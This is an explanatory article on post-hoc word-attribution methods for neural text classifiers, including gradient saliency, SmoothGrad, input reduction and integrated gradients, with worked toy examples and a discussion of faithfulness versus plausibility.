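# Explaining neural text classifiers after training, without human-marked evidence: gradients, local surrogates and teacher-student methods

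## Explaining a text classifier without marked evidence

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have built classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag hate speech, or identify the primary site of a cancer from a clinical report. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from correctly labeled texts and store what they learn across a very large number of numerical weights. They output a label and a probability but no reasons, and there are far too many weights for a person to work out the reasons by inspecting them.

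Explanation methods try to fill that gap, most often by scoring each word for its part in the decision. The methods covered here work on a trained classifier and leave it unchanged. They don't need a record of which words a person would count as evidence for the label. Most datasets have no such record, so a recurring difficulty in this subject is that there is no reference answer to check an explanation against.

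### From a film review to a probability

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, uses the one-line film review "we never feel anything for these characters" as an example. The classifier in the example takes a few steps to turn these words into a 0.95 probability that the review is negative.

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This review has seven. Classifiers differ in how they treat rare words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained several kinds on film reviews from the website IMDb. One was an LSTM, a network that processes a text in order and keeps a running memory. Its vocabulary held only the 20,000 most frequent tokens, and a single placeholder replaced all others. Another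 was BERT, a larger network that Google had already trained on general text. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller known pieces.

Next, the classifier replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In the LSTM, each embedding had 50 numbers, so the seven-word review would enter the network as 350 numbers, plus padding. The embedding values start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other weights.

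The network then combines information from different tokens. The LSTM ran over the text in both directions, so the numbers it computed at "feel" could reflect the "never" before it and the "anything" after it. A pooling step reduced the numbers from all the tokens to one fixed-length list for the whole review. BERT combines information differently, but Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also classified from a single list of numbers, the one BERT computes for a special marker at the start of the text.

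The last layer turns that list into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, and z for a logit, it comes to:

p(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_negative − z_positive))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2.94 gives the probability of 0.95 in the example, and doubling it to 5.88 raises the probability only to 0.997. When a classifier is already confident, a word can therefore add a lot to the logit but barely change the probability, so an explanation of the logit can differ from an explanation of the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), takes the logit of one chosen class as the quantity to explain.

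The mixing step makes explanation hard, and older classifiers often had none. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used a linear model that recorded only which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks a review contained, with one weight for each. A neural classifier has no single weight to look up for "never". Some networks compute attention weights, which set how much each token counts in the mixing. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) warn against treating these weights as an explanation, because they do not in general show what the prediction depended on. They think this is probably because the numbers at each position already include information from other tokens.

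### The question a post-hoc explanation answers

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that has already been trained, without changing the model. Madsen and colleagues list several questions that such explanations can answer, including which training examples influenced a prediction and what change to the text would break it. The first question on their list, and the one considered here, is which tokens are most important for the prediction. The answer is an attribution, a number for each token that many papers call a saliency score.

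An explanation should account for the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Another review in the same survey reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its true label is negative, but the example classifier gives that class a probability of only 0.18 and so classifies the review as positive. A person justifying the true label would probably point to "unfulfilling", but an explanation of the prediction should identify which tokens pushed the score towards positive.

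The alternative to post-hoc explanation is an intrinsic method, in which the model's structure is designed to supply the explanation. Madsen and colleagues give practical reasons for using post-hoc methods. These methods cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy, and they suit settings such as court cases and bank audits, where people ask for reasons after the model is in use. Madsen and colleagues also report the standing criticism that post-hoc methods can produce false explanations of models that were not designed to be explained. Intrinsic methods need checking too. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a model should not be assumed interpretable because it is called "inherently interpretable", and they give attention as an example where that claim was later challenged.

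### Human rationales and why they are scarce

The obvious way to check an attribution would be to compare it with the words a person thinks justify the label. Zaidan and colleagues called these words rationales, and asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone to see a film or not to see it.

In one review in their collection, labelled positive, the reviewer begins by wondering what film the critics can have watched. The reviewer reports their view that the film is "unfunny and dreadfully boring", then disagrees. The rationale, as Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues reproduce it, consists of the passages "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see". The annotator left "boring" unmarked because it expresses the critics' opinion, not the reviewer's.

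Few datasets contain anything like this, mostly because it takes so much time to produce. Labels can require almost no extra work, and the ones in this collection came from the numerical ratings that reviewers had given the films. For rationales, somebody has to read each text and highlight it. In a timing study with four annotators, Zaidan and colleagues found that adding rationales roughly doubled the time per review for three of them and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. One member of the team nevertheless marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 highlighted passages per review.

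Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, searched for every dataset with textual explanations and found 65, about two dozen of them with highlighted text. More than 90% of the datasets had explanations produced by people, and all but one were in English. Even when a dataset has marked evidence, the marks may cover little of the data. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, had 25,000 IMDb reviews for training but could add marked evidence from the Zaidan collection for only 1,200.

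Even where a rationale exists, it is not quite an answer key. The annotators in the timing study averaged between 5 and 11 passages per review, and only 42% of the passages that one paid student marked overlapped with anything the other had marked. The instructions told them not to go out of their way to mark everything, so an unmarked word may still be evidence. Some marked words also carry little weight. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), a follow-up on the same reviews, allows for annotators who highlight a word only because they dislike stopping in the middle of a phrase. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 56 marked tokens per review, out of an average length of 835. Zaidan and colleagues wanted the marks for training better classifiers, not for checking explanations.

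### Faithfulness and plausibility

Even if every text had rationales, they would be an imperfect check, because they record what a person takes to be the evidence, and the classifier may have used something else.

In the IMDb data, horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres, so a classifier can gain accuracy by treating the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear models trained on IMDb reviews gave "horror" one of the larger negative weights. People do not treat the word that way. When the researchers paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews without needless changes, the workers left "horror" alone.

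Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues give the example "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." Suppose a classifier labels this sentence negative entirely because of the word "horror". An expert would mark "lacks cohesion" as the evidence, not "horror". An explanation that highlights "horror" is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. An explanation that highlights "lacks cohesion" is plausible, meaning that it matches what people find convincing, but it is false as an account of this classifier.

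Scoring the two explanations against the human rationale ranks them in the wrong order. A common measure divides the number of tokens that appear in both the explanation and the rationale by the number that appear in either. "Lacks cohesion" scores 2/2, a perfect 1, while "horror" scores 0/3. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore treat agreement with human highlights as a measure of plausibility only.

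Real classifiers vary in how often they behave like the imagined one. Kaushik and colleagues tested theirs on the rewritten reviews, where the sentiment had changed but incidental words such as the genre mostly had not. A linear model trained on 1,707 of the original reviews fell from 80% accuracy to 51%, about chance, and the LSTM fell from 79.3% to 55.7%. BERT fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. These 2019 results don't show that BERT used "horror" in particular. The general pattern persists. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of classifiers meant to recognise arguments, which tend to rely on the vocabulary of the topic and miss the structure of the argument.

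Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will trust the prediction for reasons the model did not use. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot be used to assess it either, because an explanation should be equally faithful whether the prediction is right or wrong.

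Testing whether explanations help people do their work does not establish whether they reflect how the classifier reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

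Plausibility is still useful. A doctor checking a predicted diagnosis against a long clinical note needs the sentence that supports it, whatever text the classifier used. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues call this evidence, to distinguish it from explanation, and human marks are the right standard for evidence. Recent papers also separate plausibility from faithfulness. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) assumes that passages marked by medical experts are plausible and tests separately whether they are faithful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, scores the two separately, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) starts from the same distinction. The usual tests of faithfulness need no human marks, because they delete words and record how the prediction changes.

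### Three families of methods, and a classifier small enough to check

Gradient methods calculate how the classifier's score responds to small changes in each token's embedding. Surveys usually call LIME and similar methods "simplification". These methods fit a simple, readable model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's outputs and derive the explanation from the surrogate. In a teacher-student setup, a second model (the student) learns from the outputs of the classifier or its explainer (the teacher), either to serve as a stand-in or to measure how much an explanation conveys.

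With a real classifier, nobody knows the right attribution in advance. It helps to have one so small that its whole behaviour is in plain view. Let x1 be 1 if a text contains the word "dull" and 0 if it does not, and let x2 do the same for "boring". The two-word classifier computes

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

where 1 means a negative review and 0 means anything else. There are four possible texts, as far as this classifier is concerned:

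| Text contains | x1 | x2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dull" only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "boring" only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is a poor classifier, because the critics' "boring" is enough to make it call the positive review above negative. But the same behaviour occurs inside real networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with the same outputs to illustrate saturation, where one input has already pushed the output to its limit and a second adds nothing.

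The text with both words is the difficult case for every method below. Deleting either "dull" or "boring" alone leaves f at 1, but deleting both takes it to 0. The two words play identical parts, so their scores should be equal, but it is less clear what the scores should be. Scores of 0 match the effect of deleting one word. Scores of 1 match the effect either word can have alone, but they add up to 2 when the output has moved by only 1. Scores of a half add up correctly but don't match the effect of any single deletion.

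## Scoring words by the gradient

To compute a gradient score for a token, start with its embedding e, which has d numbers, and the logit z of the class to be explained. The gradient of z with respect to e is another list of d numbers:

g = (∂z/∂e_1, ∂z/∂e_2, …, ∂z/∂e_d)

Each entry is the rate at which the logit would change if the corresponding number in the embedding rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. The seven-word review enters the LSTM as 350 numbers, so it has 350 of these rates.

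Backpropagation finds the 350 rates with far less computation than estimating them by changing each number slightly in turn and rerunning the classifier. The program runs the classifier once and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the logit, one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's own rate of change according to the chain rule of calculus. When it reaches the embeddings, it has the rates for every token. Training a neural network uses the same procedure, so the software already exists.

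Gradient scoring saves a lot of time in practice. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports timings for IMDb reviews on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open language model. Gradient scores took 0.63 seconds per review, while ReAGent, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens and reruns the model, took 17.5 seconds.

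### Turning a list of numbers into one score

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) adapted gradient saliency from image recognition to text. They took the absolute value of each entry in a word's gradient and drew a grid with a row for each word and a cell for each entry. Ranking words requires reducing each row to a single number, and there are four common ways to do this. Suppose a token has the embedding e = (1, 2, 1) and the gradient g = (2, −2, 1).

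| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm: add the absolute values | 2 + 2 + 1 | 5 |
| L2 norm: square, add, take the root | √(4 + 4 + 1) | 3 |
| Mean | (2 − 2 + 1) / 3 | 0.33 |
| Dot product with the embedding | (2 × 1) + (−2 × 2) + (1 × 1) | −1 |

The two norms remove the signs before adding, so they are never negative. They measure how sensitive the logit is to a word but not whether the word counts for or against the class. In an explanation of a negative prediction, "dull" and "delightful" could both get high scores.

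The mean keeps the signs, but positive and negative entries cancel. Here the 2 and the −2 cancel, leaving 0.33. A token with the gradient (5, −5, 0) would score 0 even though the logit is more sensitive to it. The mean's sign isn't very informative either, because the mean describes what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, and no change of word does that. Atanasova and colleagues found that averaging gave some of the worst results when combined with gradient times input, and they suspect that it smooths out the differences between tokens. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which used planted evidence, also reports poor results from the mean and much better ones from the L2 norm on BERT.

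The dot product of the gradient and a word's embedding is usually called gradient times input. A negative score, such as the −1 in the table, is evidence that the word counts against the class. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the score by treating each word as a switch that brings its embedding into the network. The rate of change with respect to the switch is this dot product.

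Two papers that report results for "gradient times input" may be using quite different scores, because the name does not always refer to this dot product. Atanasova and colleagues multiplied the two lists entry by entry, which gives (2, −4, 1) for the example, and then took either the mean or the L2 norm. The mean is −0.33, which is the dot product divided by three. The L2 norm is 4.58 and has no sign.

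### What gradient times input estimates

Gradient times input can be read as a quick estimate of what would happen if the token's embedding became a list of zeros while the other tokens stayed as they were. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the slope at the current embedding in a straight line all the way to zero:

z(0) ≈ z(e) + g · (0 − e) = z(e) − g · e

Rearranging gives z(e) − z(0) ≈ g · e. The left side is the fall in the logit when the embedding is set to zero, and the right side is the score.

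For a linear classifier, the estimate is exact and the scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the output on the text minus the output with every input at zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that this does not carry over to nonlinear classifiers. Their slope changes as the inputs move toward zero, and a straight-line estimate does not account for that. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that, where the curvature is not negligible, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the size of the change in the input. This matters for text because setting a whole embedding to zero is not a small change.

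Shrikumar and colleagues give a simple case where the estimate is far too high. A unit outputs 0 until its input reaches 10, then its output rises one for one with the input. At an input of 10.01 the output is 0.01, so removing the input would lower the output by only 0.01. But the slope is 1, so gradient times input gives 1 × 10.01 = 10.01. At an input of 9.99 it gives 0, so a change of 0.02 in the input moves the score by 10.01.

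BERT and most current language models have a further problem. They are Transformers, networks that combine tokens through layers of attention, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced where gradient times input goes wrong in them. One culprit is LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result practically unchanged, and gradient times input measures exactly this sort of scaling. The scores on the input side of the step therefore sum to only a tiny fraction of the scores on the output side:

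fraction = 1 − Var / (ε + Var)

Var is the variance of the numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε of 0.00001, about one hundred-thousandth of the total is left. Attention layers also fail to preserve the total, because their weights depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants during the backward pass, then computing gradient times input as usual. In their tests, which included film reviews and tweets, the corrected version did better than the existing methods on most tasks.

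Researchers still use the uncorrected idea. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) includes gradient times input as one of its baselines. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a close variant that replaces a token's embedding with its internal activations at each layer. The paper maps which words in a prompt push a language model towards the answer HIGH or LOW, and presents these maps as illustrations, not as a statistical test.

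### Saturation

The two-word classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2), shows the opposite error, a score that is too low. Its output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. A text with both "dull" and "boring" has a sum of 2, so changing x1 or x2 slightly doesn't change f, and both gradients are 0. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs still gives 0. Both words therefore score 0, although removing them both would lower the output from 1 to 0.

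A score of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change to either word, but it is a poor explanation of why the classifier classified the text as negative. Integrated gradients, the method in the next section, addresses this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the text.

For the text with "dull" alone, the sum is exactly 1, the point where the slope changes from 1 to 0. The gradient has no single value there, so the software returns a value set by its convention. "Dull" could therefore score 1 or 0 for the same text and classifier.

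Explaining the probability instead of the logit adds another source of saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the logits. That factor is 0.0475 when p is 0.95 and only 0.003 when p is 0.997. All the tokens in a text share the factor, so their ranking stays the same, but scores from a confident prediction can't be compared with scores from an uncertain one. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between logit and probability made little difference to the rankings from plain gradients and gradient times input.

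Trained networks can also have low gradients on words that matter. Li and colleagues gave three networks the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simplest, a plain recurrent network, classified the sentence as very negative, yet it had high saliency only on "the plot is interesting". It confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so "I hate the movie" must have decided the original prediction despite having almost no saliency. Li and colleagues attributed this to first derivatives being too rough for a highly nonlinear network, but they did not show that saturation specifically was the cause.

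### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps often look noisy, with high scores scattered over inputs that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with very small changes to the input. They gradually changed an image by an amount too small to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The classifier was right at every step, but the gradient varied widely.

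Their remedy is to average. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σ ∇z(x + noise_k), for k = 1 to n

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of the input values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They worked only with images and judged the maps by eye, so these settings are at most a starting point for text. For language models, *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) recommends adding the noise to the embeddings. Each copy requires a forward and a backward pass.

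Dropping the signs changes the result here too. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The average of the absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, if a slope alternates between +1 and −1 across copies, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) also proved, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, that with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on those copies. This linear fit is a version of LIME for continuous inputs. The proof covers noise added to numbers, but not the deletion of whole words that LIME uses on text.

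Noisy copies can also be unrealistic. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the noise left in SmoothGrad's image maps to copies that fall outside the valid range. The problem is arguably worse for text, because a classifier receives only embeddings from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding with random noise added almost never matches that of any token.

Averaging does little to fix saturation unless the noise is very large. In the two-word classifier with both words present, and with x1 and x2 allowed to vary continuously, the slope is 1 only for copies in which the noise lowers x1 + x2 below 1. With σ = 0.2, that is about 2 in 10,000 copies, so each word scores 0.0002. With σ = 1, which is as large as the change from removing a word, each scores 0.24.

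### Input reduction

If importance scores are right, removing the least important words should leave the important ones behind. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure they call input reduction. They scored each word by gradient times input, removed the lowest-scoring word, rescored the rest, and repeated this for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest possible result, they also tried alternatives among the five lowest-scoring words at each step. Gradient scores led to the same removals as the slower method of deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence fell.

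They used three tasks that give the model two inputs, and shortened only one of them. In SQuAD, a model answers a question from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

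Unlike the models, people did worse with the reduced texts. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the models had got right and showed crowd workers either the original or the reduced version. The workers' score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% for sentences that follow from the premise, but only from 55.4% to 52.7% for neutral ones. When workers chose between a reduced text and one of the same length with words removed at random, they picked the reduced text between 42% and 62% of the time.

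Feng and colleagues first blame overconfidence. Training rewards high confidence on real examples and never teaches the model to have low confidence on nonsense. In one SQuAD example, the paragraph covers two football teams and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The lowest-scoring word was "Broncos". Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. They regard this as a fault of the model rather than the scores, since the low score for "Broncos" correctly showed that the model was ignoring the word.

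Their other explanation, which they call second-order sensitivity, does concern the scores. Removing an unimportant word can leave the prediction almost unchanged but still rearrange the importance of all the others. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single removal. Similarly, in the two-word classifier, "boring" starts to matter only after "dull" is removed. A ranking computed on the full text is therefore a poor predictor of the combined effect of several deletions.

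To test the overconfidence explanation, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average length of reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6.

Later work casts doubt on that explanation. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the reduction with BERT, a newer model whose confidence generally tracks its accuracy better than that of older networks. If poor confidence estimates were the cause, BERT's reduced questions should have been longer than the older networks'. But BERT's questions still shrank from an average of 11.54 words to 2.32, and in 85% of cases BERT was more confident about the reduced SQuAD question than about the original.

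When questions were reduced, two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point kept similar words. The overlap averaged 57%, against 14% for randomly shortened questions. Models trained on one dataset also did far better on reduced questions from another dataset than on random fragments. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the reduced questions may carry real signals that people cannot read. Training BERT to be unsure about these questions lowered its score on other datasets by an average of 2.7 points, though the effect varied a lot between datasets.

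The effect may be larger in question answering than in other tasks, because the paragraph stays intact. In SQuAD the most common reduced question was empty (40%), so for many questions the model reached the same answer from the paragraph alone. A classifier that takes a single text has no second input to use in this way. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis of film reviews, but give no figures.

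## Integrated gradients

Gradient times input fails on saturated outputs because it uses only the slope at the text itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along a straight line to the text from a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. The average therefore includes the part of the line where the output was still changing.

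### The formula

Write x for the numbers that enter the network, x′ for the baseline's numbers and F for the output to explain. The score of the i-th number is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The factor (x_i − x′_i) is the change in the number from the baseline to the text, so a number that is the same in both scores 0. The variable α is the position on the route, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. When α is 0.5, for example, x′ + α(x − x′) is the halfway point. The derivative is the ordinary gradient at that position. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives its average over the route, so the score is the change multiplied by the average gradient.

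Integrated gradients assigns a score to each number in a token's embedding, and these scores are added to give one score for the token. The total equals the dot product of the averaged gradient with the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline embedding. It can therefore be positive or negative, like the score from gradient times input.

In the two-word classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2), take the text with both words and a baseline of zeros. At position α, x1 and x2 both equal α, so their sum is 2α. The output rises until 2α reaches 1, which happens halfway along, and then stays flat. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second:

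score("dull") = (1 − 0) × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = ½

"Boring" gets the same score, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in f. In the text with "dull" alone, where the plain gradient had no single value, "dull" now scores 1, because the sum reaches 1 only at the end of the route and a single point adds nothing to an integral.

In an early application to text, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network's predictions of what type of answer a question calls for. As expected, the phrase "how many" scored highly for numeric answers. The scores also showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

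### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an explanation method from the faults of the model, or from side effects of altering the input. They instead listed properties that any good method should have, which they called axioms.

Sensitivity requires that if the text and the baseline differ in one input and have different outputs, that input gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test when the output is saturated. A companion axiom requires a score of 0 for any input that the function does not depend on.

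Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input. For example, min(1, x1 + x2) and 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) are the same function written in two ways, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Gradients satisfy this axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, violates it because it replaces gradients with differences between the text and the baseline at each layer, and the chain rule does not hold for differences. The axiom is not very selective, though. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy it.

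Linearity requires that if a network combines two models as a × F1 + b × F2, its scores are a times the scores for F1 plus b times the scores for F2. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote with fixed weights.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). It implies sensitivity, because if only one input differs from the baseline, that input must receive the whole change.

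Any route on which each input moves from its baseline value to its final value without reversing direction satisfies these axioms, not only the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only such route that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. Averaging over several routes also preserves this symmetry but can give different scores. With the function min(x1, x2), inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x1 the entire output of 1 because x1 is always the smaller number along the straight line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

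The axioms also do not guarantee faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different path for images, points out that nobody derived the straight-line path from such a guarantee. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour.

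### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness takes three lines. Let h(α) be the output at position α on the route:

h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x)

When α rises slightly, every input moves at its own speed, x_i − x′_i. The chain rule adds up their effects:

h′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output on the left and the sum of the scores on the right:

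F(x) − F(x′) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα = Σ_i IG_i

A kink at a single point, such as the one halfway along in the two-word classifier, does not affect the result. The same argument works for curved routes if the speeds can vary, so completeness is no reason to prefer a straight route.

The sum of the scores depends on which output F stands for. Suppose the classifier gives the review from the start a 0.95 probability of being negative and gives the baseline 0.5. The scores then add up to 0.45 if F is that probability, and to 2.94 if F is the gap between the two logits.

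### The sum used in practice

Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Each point needs one forward and one backward pass, so 300 points take about 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient. With m = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the only point is the text itself, and the formula becomes gradient times input.

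Completeness provides a check on the approximation. The error is the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′), as a share of F(x) − F(x′). In the two-word classifier with m = 5, the gradient is 1 at two of the five points, so each word scores 0.4. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, an error of 20%. With m = 25, each word scores 0.48 and the error is 4%.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the error and using more points if it is too large. The percentage can be misleading when the text and the baseline have nearly the same output, because the error is then divided by a number close to 0.

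More precision does not necessarily give better explanations. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) varied the number of points for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. Going from 10 points to 300 cut the error from 8.1% to 0.7%, but the top-scoring words did no better in a test that masked them and measured the effect on the prediction. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) also saw almost no change in such tests beyond 50 points. They chose 300 because the completeness error, especially on short texts, stopped improving at that number.

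A small error only means that the sum is close to the integral. The baseline can still be a poor one.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Every score is relative to the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the scores explain. If the baseline for the text with both "dull" and "boring" already contains "boring", only x1 changes along the route. Since x1 + x2 is always at least 1, the output stays at 1 and both words score 0. The earlier scores explained how the output rose from 0 to 1 when both words were added, while these explain the effect of adding "dull" to a text that already has "boring". Sarpong and Commey include the baseline among the choices that a study should report.

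For images, a black picture is a natural baseline because it is a valid input that shows no object. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near 0, and recommended replacing every embedding with zeros. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, but acknowledged that a text of all-zero embeddings is not a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients of a question-answering model, suggested the zero baseline as a possible cause, and called the choice of a better one an open issue.

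A second option is a baseline of padding tokens, which fill up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), which uses padding in a different method, argues that a model learns to treat these tokens as uninformative because they appear whatever the text or label is. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, disagrees, arguing that the padding embedding is untrained and so could lie close to a meaningful word by accident. Padding baselines remain in use, for example in *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records.

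Bastings and colleagues list the embedding of the unknown token, which some models use for words outside their vocabulary, as another option for the baseline. This token arguably represents a rare word rather than the absence of a word.

BERT also has a mask token, which replaced random words during its original training so that the network could learn to guess them. Enguehard therefore argues that the mask embedding should ideally be as close to one word as to any other. The case for using the mask as a baseline is stronger for the diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which learned to predict masked tokens at every position. Models that generate one token after another have no such trained baseline.

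Experiments disagree about which baseline is best. Enguehard ran integrated gradients on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a BERT variant, each with three sets of film reviews. He measured comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-scoring words are removed. Replacing the padding baseline with the mask token raised comprehensiveness in all nine combinations, for example from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT on SST2. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) measured how close the output for each baseline was to 0. With a baseline of 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for mask tokens and 0.69 for padding. With a single token, the two were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

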